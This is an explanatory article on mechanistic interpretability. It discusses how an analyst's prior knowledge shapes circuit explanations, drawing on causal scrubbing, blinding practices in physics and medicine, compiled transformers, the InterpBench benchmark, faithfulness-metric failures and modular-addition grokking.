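# How knowing the answer in advance shapes mechanistic explanations of neural networks

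## What a mechanistic explanation is and what an analyst may know beforehand

Mechanistic interpretability is a field of AI research that tries to work out how trained neural networks compute their outputs. A neural network is a long sequence of arithmetic operations, controlled by numbers that an automatic training process sets rather than a programmer. Anyone who has the network's file can read all of these numbers, but reading them explains almost nothing. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) describes the field's aim as finding intelligible algorithms that faithfully simplify a model's known but opaque low-level details. A mechanistic explanation describes such an algorithm by following the computation step by step, from input to output, through the network's parts.

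Researchers have had their clearest successes in explaining networks they already knew much about, either because someone had built the network by hand or because the mathematics of its task was well understood. Such knowledge can lead an analyst to the right explanation, but it can also make a wrong explanation seem correct.

### The parts of a network

A network's weights are numbers learned in training and fixed afterward. Its activations are the numbers it computes for each input by multiplying and adding with the weights. A neuron is a single position in a layer of activations.

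Most current work concerns the transformer, the design behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding. That list starts off the residual stream, a running record for each token that every later part of the network reads from and adds to. *Tracr* (2023), which introduced a tool for turning written programs into transformer weights, likens the stream to a memory through which earlier layers pass information to later ones. Because each part only adds, the stream at any depth is a plain sum:

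stream after layer ℓ = embedding + the outputs of all components up to layer ℓ

This is convenient because it lets a researcher split the computation into separate contributions, one per component (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026).

Two kinds of component write to the stream, attention heads and multi-layer perceptron (MLP) layers. Attention heads move information between tokens. One set of weights, W_QK, scores how strongly each position should draw on each other position, and a second set, W_OV, determines what the head copies across. An induction head, for example, helps a model continue a repeated phrase. If the text contained "Harry Potter" earlier and now reads "Harry", the head draws on the token that followed "Harry" last time and raises the score of "Potter". MLP layers work on one position at a time and, according to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026),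 add new concepts to the stream. They compute MLP(x) = σ(xW₁)W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are weight matrices and σ is a simple nonlinear function, often one that replaces negative numbers with zero. After the last layer, the model turns the stream into a score for every possible next token.

### Features, circuits and the choice of basis

A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, often as a direction in its activations. A circuit is a subset of components that, according to some researcher, carries out a particular computation. Single neurons and attention heads tend to respond to several unrelated features. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) concludes that neurons, heads and layers are all poor units for dividing a network into parts. One proposed reason is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it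 has dimensions. It can do this if each feature is active only rarely.

So the analyst has to choose a basis, meaning the set of directions in which to write the activations down. The choice matters even in a trivial case. Suppose two neurons have activations a and b, and the next layer replaces them with

a′ = 0.72a + 0.96b

b′ = 0.96a + 1.28b

We can't see a purpose in these four coefficients. Without changing the layer, we can describe the same activations along different axes, using p = 0.6a + 0.8b and q = 0.8a − 0.6b. Substituting gives p′ = 2p and q′ = 0, so the layer doubles p and erases q. If p tracked whether a noun was plural and q whether it had a capital letter, anyone could state in a sentence what the layer does.

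An analyst could find p and q by trying every angle when there are only two neurons, but with thousands of dimensions there are too many directions to try them all. The analyst then needs some reason to try the right ones first, such as knowing the mathematics of the task. Without such a reason, researchers often turn to a sparse autoencoder, a second network that they train to rewrite activations as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They hope that those directions will match features nobody thought to look for, though the method has serious known faults.

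### The usual tests

Sharkey and colleagues divide mechanistic explanation into three steps: break the network into parts, propose what each part does, and check the proposal. They add that researchers in the field have too often treated proposals as if they had already been checked. Researchers commonly use four kinds of test for the third step.

Probing tests whether a network's activations contain some piece of information. A researcher picks a property of the input, such as whether a sentence is in the past tense, and trains a small classifier to predict it from the activations. If the classifier succeeds, the activations contain the information, but the network may not use it. Because someone has to label the training examples, a probe can find only concepts that a person has already thought of and defined fairly precisely.

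Ablation removes a component's contribution and measures what happens to performance. The simplest version sets the component's activations to zero, and another sets them to their average. *Causal Scrubbing*, a 2022 account of a testing method by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, objects to both. The claim being tested is usually that a component carries no information relevant to the task, but zeroing the component tests whether the network still works when those activations are zero. Later layers may receive values that never occurred in training and fail for that reason alone. Redwood Research prefers resampling, which replaces the component's activation with its activation on another, randomly chosen input. This keeps the values in their normal range and removes only their connection to the current input.

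Activation patching replaces an activation with one from a deliberately chosen prompt. For example, an analyst can run the model on "the capital of Italy is", copy one activation, and insert it while the model processes "the capital of France is". If the answer changes from "Paris" to "Rome", that activation carries information that distinguishes the two prompts. The experiment doesn't reveal how the model represents what the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city, so the choice of prompts limits in advance what the analyst can find. *Position* (2026), a call for stricter reporting standards, argues that causal claims from such experiments depend on assumptions that researchers should state and test.

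Causal scrubbing tests a whole hypothesis at once by resampling everything that should not matter if the hypothesis is right. Redwood Research illustrates it with a toy network that receives three numbers. The hypothesis is that component A checks whether the first number exceeds 3, component B checks whether the second does, component D combines the two checks with an "or", and the third number and component C play no part. If this is right, A's activation on the input (5, 6, 7) should be interchangeable with its activation on (8, 0, 4), because the first number exceeds 3 in both. The experimenter therefore swaps one for the other, and can replace C's activation with one from any input. The procedure works backwards from the output, makes every swap that the hypothesis permits, and measures how much of the original performance remains.

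The researchers applied this harsh test to a small transformer that judges whether parentheses balance, setting 100% as the intact network's performance and 0% as the performance with shuffled labels. Two partial versions of their explanation recovered 88% and 84%. The full version recovered 72%, because a more specific hypothesis permits more swaps; a single run could mix activations from as many as 51 inputs. A simple account of induction heads in a two-layer model recovered 35%. After the researchers amended it, for example by letting the head compare three consecutive tokens instead of one, it recovered 86%.

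An explanation can score highly and still be wrong. If two properties always occur together in the data, no swap can separate them, so a detector of one will pass as a detector of the other. An analyst who expected the first property could not tell from the score that the model was detecting the second. Buck Shlegeris, who helped develop the method, later described its main contribution as negative results about interpretability, and doubted that anyone had ever produced a very faithful explanation of a model larger than a toy model.

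### Levels of foreknowledge

The analyst has to supply the hypothesis for each of these tests, which means deciding what to probe for, what to delete and which prompts to compare. Analysts make these decisions with very different amounts of information.

| What the analyst knows before looking | Typical subject | What can expose a wrong explanation |
|---|---|---|
| The program itself | A network that somebody wrote by hand or compiled from code | The program |
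| The task and its mathematics | A small network trained on arithmetic | The mathematics, plus experiments on the network |
| The task but not the algorithm | A tiny network trained on a simple made-up problem | Correct outputs, plus experiments |
| Only that somebody planted an answer | A language model with a hidden behaviour | The planter's own record |
| Nothing | An ordinary pretrained language model | Experiments alone |

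Anyone can look up the mechanism only in the first row. Knowing the mathematics of a task doesn't reveal the mechanism, because several algorithms may give the same answers and training may have settled on any of them. A planter's record shows which behaviour went into the model, but usually not how the weights produce it. Fewer studies belong in the last row than it seems, because studies of circuits in language models normally begin with a task that human researchers defined, which brings in human concepts from the start.

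The rows describe the analyst's position, so the same network can belong in different rows for different people. The maker of a compiled transformer knows how it works, while a colleague who receives only the weights has to work it out. Ground truth, which is whatever somebody independently knows about the network, is therefore different from foreknowledge, which is what the analyst knows beforehand. The most informative arrangement is what researchers call a blind study, in which ground truth exists but the analyst sees it only afterwards.

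Published findings are relevant to all five rows, because once a paper has reported a mechanism in one network, everyone who studies a similar network has something to look for. Physicists have tried to measure this effect in their own field. In *Blind Analysis in Nuclear and Particle Physics*, Klein and Roodman compared past measurements of four quantities, including the lifetime of the neutron, with the averages published at the time and with the modern values. The measurements were closer to the old averages. On a standard measure of misfit, where lower is better, about 83 measurements scored 131 against the old averages and 250 against the modern values. They are cautious about the cause, since laboratories that share a technique also share its errors.

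### Confirmation bias, easy problems and honest prior knowledge

Confirmation bias is the tendency to seek, notice and accept evidence that fits what one already expects, usually without intending to. According to *Confirmation Bias in Studies of Nestmate Recognition*, a paper on animal behaviour research, observations are most vulnerable to it when the variable lacks a clear definition, the subject is hard to perceive, the assessment is subjective and the observer has an interest in the result. Interpretability research can meet all four conditions. For example, "feature" has no agreed formal definition, and a common way to label a neuron is to collect the inputs that activate it most strongly and judge by eye what they have in common. Sharkey and colleagues point out that this procedure yields plausible labels even for arbitrarily chosen directions.

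Knowing the answer beforehand can also affect when an analyst stops testing. In circuit research, people propose an explanation, then test and revise it until they are satisfied, and their papers rarely show the rounds in between. Klein and Roodman quote a post-mortem on measurements of the speed of light that describes the same habit. Investigators look for mistakes only while their result disagrees with the accepted figure, and stop once the two roughly match. Four measurements from the 1930s were all off by about 17 kilometres per second.

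The problem remains when an AI does the work. In *Failing to Falsify*, Jhaveri, GX-Chen and colleagues (2026) gave eleven language models a classic psychological task. The player proposes triples of numbers, learns whether each one fits a hidden rule, and tries to guess the rule. The models often proposed triples that would confirm their current guess. Instructions that countered this habit raised the average rate at which the models discovered the rule from 42% to 56%.

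Choosing easy problems is a different fault. Sharkey and colleagues say researchers have picked tasks because they were simple to define and study, and call this "streetlight interpretability." An explanation of an easy task can be correct and still be a poor guide to how well the same methods would work on tasks not chosen for convenience. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) reasonably lists both cherry-picking and confirmation bias as sources of an overly optimistic picture. However, they need different remedies, since harder problems address cherry-picking and blinding addresses confirmation bias.

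Researchers may also use what they already know. Someone who knows that a network sorts numbers should look for comparisons. Such knowledge suggests hypotheses, and it does no harm as long as the tests that follow could refute them and the researcher would accept that result. The repair of the induction hypothesis is a borderline case. The researchers changed the hypothesis after seeing a poor score, which is how people hold on to a favoured idea. But they published the scores from before and after the changes, 35% and 86%, and listed what they changed, so readers can judge how much revision the hypothesis needed.

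### What blinding changes in other sciences

Biology and medicine have better measurements of the effect of expectation than interpretability does. In one early experiment, students who believed their rats were bred to solve mazes well recorded better performances than students who believed theirs were bred to solve them badly, though all the rats were ordinary and randomly assigned. *Evidence of Experimental Bias in the Life Sciences* (Holman, Head and colleagues, 2015) looked for the same effect in published work. It compared 83 pairs of similar studies in evolutionary biology, one blind and one not. The unblinded study reported the larger effect in 53 pairs, and on average its effects were about 27% larger. In an automated search of thousands of other papers, unblinded papers had a higher share of statistically significant results, but exact p-values showed no detectable difference. These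 comparisons of published studies are correlational, and unblinded studies may differ from blind ones in other ways.

Clinical trials allow a cleaner comparison, because two assessors can judge the same patients. *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, 2012) covers 21 trials in which one assessor knew who had received the treatment and another did not. The assessors who knew exaggerated the treatment's benefit, measured as an odds ratio, by 36% on average. A slight bias in a few doubtful cases was enough to produce this difference. In the typical trial, the two assessors agreed on 78% of patients, and reclassifying about 3% of patients would have removed the difference.

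*Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects* (2020), however, compared blinded trials with separate unblinded ones and found no average difference. This could mean that blinding matters less than people think, or that other differences between the trials hid its effect. Comparisons within a single trial avoid much of this second problem, and they do show a bias, though *The impact of blinding on trial results* (Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues, 2023) gives a lower estimate of roughly 14%. The kind of outcome seems to matter most. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* reports a negligible effect in studies that combined objective and subjective outcomes. For subjective outcomes alone, Wang, Parpia and colleagues (2024), in *Compelling evidence from meta-epidemiological studies demonstrates overestimation of effects in randomized trials*, are highly certain that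 unblinded assessors overestimate treatment effects. They remain uncertain about the effect of blinding data analysts, whose work is perhaps closest to an interpretability researcher's. The medical evidence therefore applies most directly to the steps where a person looks at activations and decides what they mean.

Physicists have gone further and blinded the analysis itself. In 1932 Frank Dunnington, who was measuring the electron's charge-to-mass ratio, asked his machinist to build the apparatus with an angle close to, but not exactly, 340 degrees. He could not compute his result without the exact angle, and he left it unknown until the rest of the work was complete. Stanford News (2015), reporting on a *Nature* essay by the social psychologist Robert MacCoun and the physicist Saul Perlmutter, describes modern versions in which a computer adds noise, shifts the values or scrambles the labels,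 so that researchers must settle their analytic choices without seeing whom the choices favour. After lifting the blind, they may continue the analysis, but they have to report anything further as "post-blind", and readers give it less credence.

Blinding can lead analysts to overlook an obvious signal. Klein and Roodman tell of a physicist whose team concentrated on reducing background noise while looking for a rare particle decay, and missed a signal that was visible in the data from the first day. Blinding also does not correct for faulty instruments. None of the physicists' methods works when a person has to inspect events one at a time and decide which to keep. This is the most awkward limit for interpretability, because much of the work is inspection of that kind. An analyst who must look at the activations can still work without knowing the task, the program or the planted behaviour,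 provided that someone else knows it and does not reveal it.

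## Systems built by hand: a microprocessor and compiled transformers

When people have designed a system, its full mechanism is documented, so researchers can check a method of analysis against it. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tested the methods of neuroscience this way on the MOS 6502, the processor of the Apple I and, in a nearly identical version, of the Atari Video Game System. Another team had photographed the chip and reconstructed the wiring of its 3,510 transistors accurately enough for a simulation to run the original games. Jonas and Kording treated the simulated chip as a brain and three games, Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall, as its behaviours. They could record the activity of every transistor and disable any one of them, far more access than anyone has to a human brain.

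### Neuroscience methods on a known chip

| Analysis | What it appeared to show | What is true of the chip |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their wiring | Several types, like types of brain cell | There is one physical type of transistor |
| Destroying one transistor at a time | 186 transistors that only one game needs | Transistors carry out simple functions such as addition, and none is specific to a game |
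| Comparing each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors strongly tuned to brightness | None of the five published examples relates directly to brightness |
| Correlating 64 transistors | Weak links between pairs, strong coordination overall, as in brains | The interactions are very simple, so these statistics reveal little about function |
| Averaging activity over regions | Brain-like rhythms that differ by region | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
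| Predicting one region's activity from another's past | A map of which region influences which | Some links are right, while others are missing or spurious |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns over time | Patterns that follow the clock and the read-write signal | Both signals are real but explain little of the processing |

The second analysis is what interpretability researchers call ablation. Jonas and Kording forced one transistor at a time permanently on and checked whether each game still drew its first frame. For 1,560 transistors no game did, and for 1,565 it made no difference. The rest stopped only some of the games, and a researcher without the chip's design might have called some of these "Donkey Kong transistors". Such a transistor could belong to an adder that Donkey Kong needs while starting up. The measurements were accurate, but starting a game involves so many kinds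 of computation that researchers can infer little from a failed start about what the transistor did. Jonas and Kording think the experiment would have been more informative if the processor had been repeating a single arithmetic operation.

The last analysis in the table resembles a sparse autoencoder, since both express activity as a sum of a few learned patterns. It also relied more than the others on knowing the answer. The researchers chose six patterns because that number gave the most interpretable results, and they could label the patterns only by comparing them with 25 signals whose purposes they already knew.

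In "Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?", Jonas and Kording suggest that better theory would have helped, because someone who knows that processors contain adders can look for one. Foreknowledge of this kind is useful. But Jonas and Kording also knew how the chip worked, so they recognised each misleading result immediately. Real outsiders might have followed a false lead for a while and then dropped it, or built on it. The study therefore shows that respected methods can produce plausible, wrong explanations even with complete data. It leaves open whether outsiders could eventually work out the chip.

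### A program written as a transformer

To run a similar check on interpretability methods, researchers need a transformer whose design is already known. In *Thinking Like Transformers*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2021) introduced RASP, a language for writing such a transformer, with instructions that correspond to its parts. An elementwise operation changes the value at each position separately, as an MLP layer does. "Select" compares every pair of positions and marks the pairs that meet a condition, and "aggregate" averages the values at the marked positions. Together, these two instructions correspond to an attention head. Tracr, a compiler built mainly at Google DeepMind, added the step of producing actual weights, which Weiss and colleagues had not done.

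This program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input "xacx" it gives:

| | 1st token: x | 2nd token: a | 3rd token: c | 4th token: x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| is_x | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Positions that prevs selects | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| frac_prevs | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

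Tracr compiles the program into a transformer whose residual stream has 14 labeled dimensions. Twelve encode the input token, its position, and a constant 1. The other two hold the variables is_x and frac_prevs.

The first line of the program becomes an MLP layer that works as a lookup table. If the dimension labelled "tokens:x" contains a 1, the layer writes a 1 into is_x. The second line becomes the W_QK weights of an attention head. They give equal scores to the current position and all earlier ones, so the head divides its attention evenly among them. The third line becomes the head's W_OV weights, which read is_x and write to frac_prevs. At the third token, the head gives a third of its attention to each of "x", "a" and "c", reads 1, 0 and 0, and writes 1/3. The network has two more layers that do nothing, because the architecture has to alternate attention and MLP layers.

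Tracr reserves separate directions for each variable throughout the network, at right angles to those of every other variable. This settles the choice of basis, which is otherwise one of the analyst's hardest decisions. In the earlier example of two neurons with four puzzling coefficients, this would be like receiving the layer already written in terms of p and q. Even without the labels, an analyst has an advantage, because each variable has its own axes and most weights are zero.

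Rotating the residual stream and adjusting every matrix that reads from it or writes to it would remove this advantage. The network would give the same outputs, but each variable would be spread across all 14 numbers. A method that worked on the original but failed on the rotated copy would have depended on the variables lining up with the axes. A builder can also withhold the program, as happened with a puzzle network that computes the hash function MD5.

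### What compression does to the labels

Trained networks probably store many features in superposition, which compiled ones avoid. To study this, *Tracr*'s developers squeezed compiled models into narrower residual streams. They trained one matrix W, which every layer used to read from and write to the narrower stream, and froze all other weights. Training minimised

loss = error in the final output + Σ over layers (original layer output − compressed layer output)²

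so it penalised the compressed network for departing from the original at any layer, even if the final answer was right.

The program that counts "x" worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with 14. The developers examined how the 8-dimensional version represented each labelled variable. The variables the program needs (is_x, frac_prevs and the input label for "x") mostly kept separate directions. The labels for "a", "b" and "c" disappeared, since the program never has to tell those letters apart. The position labels overlapped, as expected under superposition. The developers could interpret this result only because they knew the original variables and what the program did with them.

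A second program, which sorts distinct numbers, turned out differently. It finds each number's place by counting how many of the numbers are no larger, and a second attention layer then moves the number there. After compression, the network still sorted almost perfectly, but its layer outputs no longer matched the original's. Their average cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, stayed at about 0.8. The compiled network had stored the target place as a list of on/off values, one per possible place. The compressed network apparently stored it as a single number, despite the penalty.

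The compiler's labels therefore no longer described the network exactly, even though only one matrix had been trained.

### Training a network to follow a known circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *INTERPBENCH* to provide networks with known circuits and more natural weights than compiled transformers have. They used a compiled transformer as a template and trained a second network to have the same causal structure. They matched each component of the template's circuit to a counterpart in the new network and deliberately left some of the new network's components without a role.

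Every training step uses two inputs, a base b and a source s. A "swap" means resampling one component from s while the network runs on b. The training objective has three parts:

- matching loss = difference between the template's output after a swap and the new network's output after swapping the counterpart
- strictness loss = difference between the correct answer for b and the new network's output after swapping a component that has no role
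- behaviour loss = difference between the correct answer for b and the new network's output with no swap

An earlier method used only the matching and behaviour losses. It never intervened on the components without a role, so they could still affect the output, and Gupta and colleagues found that some of them did in networks trained this way. The strictness loss discourages this, because if a component carries useful information about the input, replacing its value with one from a different input will make the output wrong.

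The collection, InterpBench, has 86 networks with one task each. Eighty-five follow Tracr programs, for tasks such as removing repeated tokens or flagging spam keywords, and one follows a simplified version of a circuit previously found in the language model GPT-2. The main evaluation used 16 of the Tracr-based networks, all trained until they passed every swap test on held-out data.

The weights of InterpBench networks look more natural than those of compiled ones. For counting "x", Gupta and colleagues compared each network's distribution of weights with that of a normally trained network, using KL divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions. The InterpBench network scored 0.16 and the compiled one 6.87. This is a modest test of realism, since two networks can have the same distribution of weights but in quite different arrangements.

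InterpBench's added realism makes its ground truth less certain. Training determines which attention head does a job, but not how the head does it internally. Whether the other components play no part also depends on the test. Swapping them one at a time, or setting them to their average, changed almost nothing, but setting them to zero sometimes changed many answers. When Gupta and colleagues replaced all of them with their averages at once, the network that counts "x" gave no answers within 0.05 of the correct value. They point out that removing so much at once can push any network into abnormal states, and that many researchers distrust zero ablation, but they also concede that the circuits may not be entirely accurate. InterpBench's ground truth rests partly on the same kind of intervention it is supposed to help evaluate, whereas a compiled network follows its program by construction.

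### How circuit-discovery methods scored

Researchers have so far used the benchmark mainly to compare programs that search for circuits automatically. ACDC works backwards from the output, replaces the signal on one connection at a time, and discards the connections where this makes little difference. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects of all these replacements at once from gradients, which describe how the output responds to tiny changes. A refined version, EAP-IG, averages gradients taken at several points. Subnetwork probing learns which parts of the network to keep, which can be whole components or single connections.

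Gupta and colleagues scored each method by how well it ranked true connections above false ones, and compared the other methods with ACDC across the 16 networks.

| Method compared with ACDC | Chance that a random ACDC score is higher (ties count half) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 91% | 0.00006 |
| Subnetwork probing, components | 74% | 0.0004 |
| EAP-IG | 56% | 0.10 |
| Subnetwork probing, connections | 54% | 0.03 |

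In an earlier comparison, which relied largely on circuits that people had worked out by hand, ACDC and component-level subnetwork probing performed about equally well. The new benchmark showed a clear difference between them. It showed no clear difference between ACDC and EAP-IG, but with 16 networks this is weak evidence that the two are equally good. ACDC also tended to do better on the compiled networks than on the InterpBench versions of the same tasks, so tests on compiled networks alone would have overstated how well it works.

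The benchmark itself may partly explain the ranking. Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks until they passed every test. Small gradients would put gradient-based methods at a disadvantage, although EAP-IG still performed well.

### When the better score goes to the worse circuit

Researchers have no known correct circuit to compare against in an ordinary language model, so they usually judge a circuit by its faithfulness. They replace the signals from everything outside the circuit and measure how closely the output matches the intact model's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two circuits gets the higher faithfulness score.

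They started from ten InterpBench circuits and four that researchers had identified in pretrained language models. They made altered versions of each by removing some parts and adding the same number from outside the circuit. For instance, a 20% edit of a circuit with 24 connections removes five and adds five others. They used no search algorithm, so any failure had to come from the scoring.

Each circuit received two scores. The faithfulness score F was the negative of the average KL divergence between the intact model's output probabilities and the circuit's. The behaviour score Q was the share of answers on 100 new prompts that agreed with the intact model's (for one task, the share that were correct). Geng and colleagues always measured Q by resampling the outside signals from other prompts. For F they also tried averages and zeros. They counted a pair as misranked if

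Q(better) > Q(worse) but F(worse) > F(better)

The table gives the results for pairs of altered circuits. The rates are ranges across tasks, and the last column gives the median loss in Q, in percentage points, from trusting F on a misranked pair.

| Replacement for outside signals | Misranked, pretrained models | Misranked, InterpBench | Median loss (pretrained; InterpBench) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations from another prompt | 4.4–7.8% | 0.7–16.3% | 1.0; 0.5 |
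| Average activations | 6.2–24.7% | 1.1–21.6% | 3.0; 1.5 |
| Zeros | 18.6–53.4% | 8.4–70.2% | 14.1; 13.7 |

With resampling, most mistakes are between circuits of nearly equal quality. Some disagreement is unavoidable in these cases, because F compares whole probability distributions and Q compares only answers. But in about a quarter of the InterpBench mistakes under resampling, the circuit that F ranked higher reproduced at least 5 points less of the model's behaviour. Using zeros instead gives much worse results. In one InterpBench task, F with zeros wrongly ranked the known circuit and an altered one in 72% of comparisons, and the circuit it ranked higher reproduced on average 61 points less of the model's behaviour.

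Geng and colleagues attribute these failures to "context distortion". Replacing the outside signals also changes the inputs of the parts that remain, which then compute under conditions that never occur in the intact model. Suppose that a component outside the circuit always outputs 5, and that a component inside needs this 5 to reach its threshold. Replacing the 5 with zero stops the inside component from activating, even though the constant carries no information and so seems to have no place in an explanation. A worse circuit that happens to include the source of the constant may then score higher. InterpBench's strictness loss permits such constants, which probably helps explain why replacing signals with zero works so badly on its networks. Resampling would preserve a constant, but it can still give a component signals that do not fit the current prompt.

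To test this account, the team took 100 misranked pairs and restored some of the signals that both circuits receive from the rest of the intact model. In 96 cases they found a set of signals that corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. In 60 cases, restoring about 5% of the available groups of connections was enough. However, they tried up to 50 sets per pair, and some close rankings might flip under almost any change. The 96 corrections would be easier to interpret if we knew how often the same search overturns correct rankings.

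The problem also affects circuits that search methods find. For ACDC, EAP, EAP-IG and connection-level subnetwork probing, resampling misranked between 13.2% and 24.4% of pairs in the pretrained models, depending on the method. Geng and colleagues acknowledge that Q measures behaviour, and that a circuit can reproduce a model's answers without containing its real mechanism. An analyst who knows the true circuit can notice when the score ranks an altered circuit above it, but someone studying a pretrained model can't make that check because the true circuit is unknown.

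### Whether training produces such structure

Recovering the circuit of a hand-built network shows that a method can find that kind of structure. But experiments with RASP suggest that ordinary training often doesn't produce such structure.

Weiss and colleagues wrote programs for eight tasks, such as reversing a sequence, sorting it and checking parentheses, and trained transformers of the size each program required. The best network for each task was between 96% and 100% accurate. The researchers then compared the networks' attention patterns with the programs'. The patterns matched on one task, partly matched on another and did not match on the other six.

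For reversing a sequence, the network only partly matched the program. One head fetched the token from the opposite end, as in the program. Another was meant to attend evenly to all positions to help compute the sequence's length, but it favoured the last position. For sorting, networks with one layer fewer than the program needed still averaged 99% accuracy. They seem to have counted each token's occurrences and built the sorted sequence from the counts, which is possible when there are few distinct tokens. An analyst who knew only the written program would have looked for the wrong algorithm.

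Attention patterns are only part of a mechanism, so a mismatch in them doesn't prove that the rest of the mechanism differs too. But the networks could learn solutions like the written ones. When Weiss and colleagues also rewarded networks for imitating the programs' attention patterns on three of the harder tasks, the networks learned similar patterns and exceeded 99% accuracy.

Friedman, Wettig and Chen (2023), in *Learning Transformer Programs*, worked in the opposite direction from Tracr. They constrained a transformer so that they could always translate its weights into a program, trained it, and read the resulting Python code. A person can write a program that reverses a sequence of any length in three short steps. A network just large enough for this solution reached only about 24% accuracy when trained from random weights. When the researchers set the key parts by hand and trained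 the rest, two of three runs reached 99.9%. Their best learned program for the task, from a larger search, ran to 1,893 lines, or 713 after automatic pruning, which suggests that training may produce a program no person would write even when the program has to be readable.

The builders of these benchmarks do not claim that methods that succeed on them will also succeed on language models. *Tracr* describes tests on compiled models as a minimum bar, and Gupta and colleagues say that a method which cannot find the right circuit in their small networks will not give faithful results in a state-of-the-art language model. This is a sensible reason to require the test, which lets researchers discard bad methods with little effort. But the reasoning holds only if the method itself caused the failure. EAP came last on InterpBench, and if the cause was the unusually small gradients left by the benchmark's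 training, that result is weak evidence of how EAP would do on a normally trained network.

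## Modular addition: trained networks on a task whose mathematics is known

Modular addition works like addition on a clock face. Three hours after 10 o'clock it is 1 o'clock, because the count starts again after 12. In general, (a + b) mod p is the remainder after dividing a + b by p. An analyst studying a network trained on this task knows every correct answer and several ways to compute it, but not which way the network learned.

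### The task and grokking

Nanda, Chan and colleagues trained small transformers to add two numbers, a and b, modulo 113 (*Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, 2023). The input has three tokens (a, b and an equals sign), and the network gives a score to each of the 113 possible answers. The main network had one layer, four attention heads and 512 MLP neurons. They trained it on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs and tested it on the rest. They used weight decay, which shrinks all weights a little at every step and so favours solutions with small weights.

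The network had memorised the training questions after about 1,400 passes through them, but it did badly on unseen questions. Nothing visible changed for thousands of passes. Then, after about 10,000 passes, its accuracy on unseen questions rose to nearly 100%. Researchers call this delayed jump grokking, and a team at OpenAI first reported it in 2022. In Nanda and colleagues' experiments, it didn't happen without weight decay or another form of regularisation.

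### Addition as rotation

The algorithm found in the trained networks represents each number a as a rotation by the angle wa, where w = 2πk/p and k is a whole number called the frequency. Rotating by wa and then by wb gives a rotation by w(a + b). Since p steps of size w make exactly k full turns, a + b and its remainder after division by p give the same rotation, so the algorithm needs no separate step to take the remainder.

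The network does this in three steps:

1. The embedding supplies cos(wa), sin(wa), cos(wb) and sin(wb). This is easy, because the network only has to store a table with one entry per number.
2. The attention and MLP layers combine them:
   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)
   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. The output weights, which contain cos(wc) and sin(wc) for every possible answer c, turn these into scores:
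   score(c) = cos(w(a + b))cos(wc) + sin(w(a + b))sin(wc) = cos(w(a + b − c))

A cosine is largest when its angle is zero or a whole number of turns, so the correct answer gets the highest score. Step 2 is the difficult one because the network has to multiply two quantities that both depend on the input.

For p = 5, a = 3 and b = 4, the correct answer is 2. With k = 1, w is 72 degrees, so the two numbers become rotations of 216 and 288 degrees. These add up to 504 degrees, or 144 after removing a full turn, which is the rotation for 2. The first row of the table shows the scores, and the second row repeats the calculation with k = 2.

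| | c = 0 | c = 1 | c = 2 | c = 3 | c = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| k = 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 |
| k = 2 | 0.309 | −0.809 | 1 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
| Sum | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The correct answer leads by 0.691 with one frequency and by 2.5 with two. The lead grows because both waves peak at the correct answer and partly cancel everywhere else.

Combining frequencies matters more when the modulus is larger. Modulo 113 with k = 14, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, almost as much as the correct one. With k = 35 it scores −0.990, so adding the two waves puts its total far below that of the correct answer. An answer that is wrong by 16 scores above 0.96 at both frequencies, but k = 52 gives it a negative score. The main network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). Four other networks, trained from different random starting weights, used three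 or four each, and the sets of frequencies differed.

### Finding the right basis

A Fourier transform rewrites a list of numbers as a sum of waves. It is a change of basis, like the earlier change from two neurons' activations to p and q, and it loses no information. Suppose that one dimension of an embedding has these values for the numbers 0 to 4:

3.00, 4.73, −0.08, −4.78, −2.88

It's hard to see a rule in this list. In the Fourier basis, the list is 3cos(72°n) + 4sin(72°n), so only two of the five coefficients are nonzero.

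For the numbers 0 to 112, the Fourier basis consists of a constant plus a cosine and a sine at each of 56 frequencies. Nanda and colleagues found only six of these frequencies at a noticeable size in the embedding, whereas all 56 should have appeared at roughly equal strength if waves had no special role in the network. The later layers used five of the six. The weights from the 512 neurons to the 113 scores can be approximated by ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of these five frequencies, with an error below 0.55%. For one neuron, a constant and eight terms at frequency 42 explained more than 90% of the variance in its activations across all 12,769 questions.

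The researchers seem to have found this basis by looking at plots. The paper's list of contributions credits Tom Lieberum with discovering that the network's activations were periodic. *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking* (Nanda and Lieberum, 2022), an earlier account of the project, calls this the "key motivating observation" for using Fourier transforms. In a 2023 interview on the podcast AXRP, Nanda said that he stared at the weights for a week and a half before he understood the algorithm, and that it was "emphatically not obvious in foresight". He also knew of a DeepMind researcher who had come up with the algorithm independently.

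The researchers did not begin with the answer, but their knowledge of the task still helped. The activations form regular stripes only if the plot lists the inputs in numerical order. If someone had given them the same network with its 113 tokens randomly labeled, they would not have seen the stripes that gave them a reason to try a Fourier transform.

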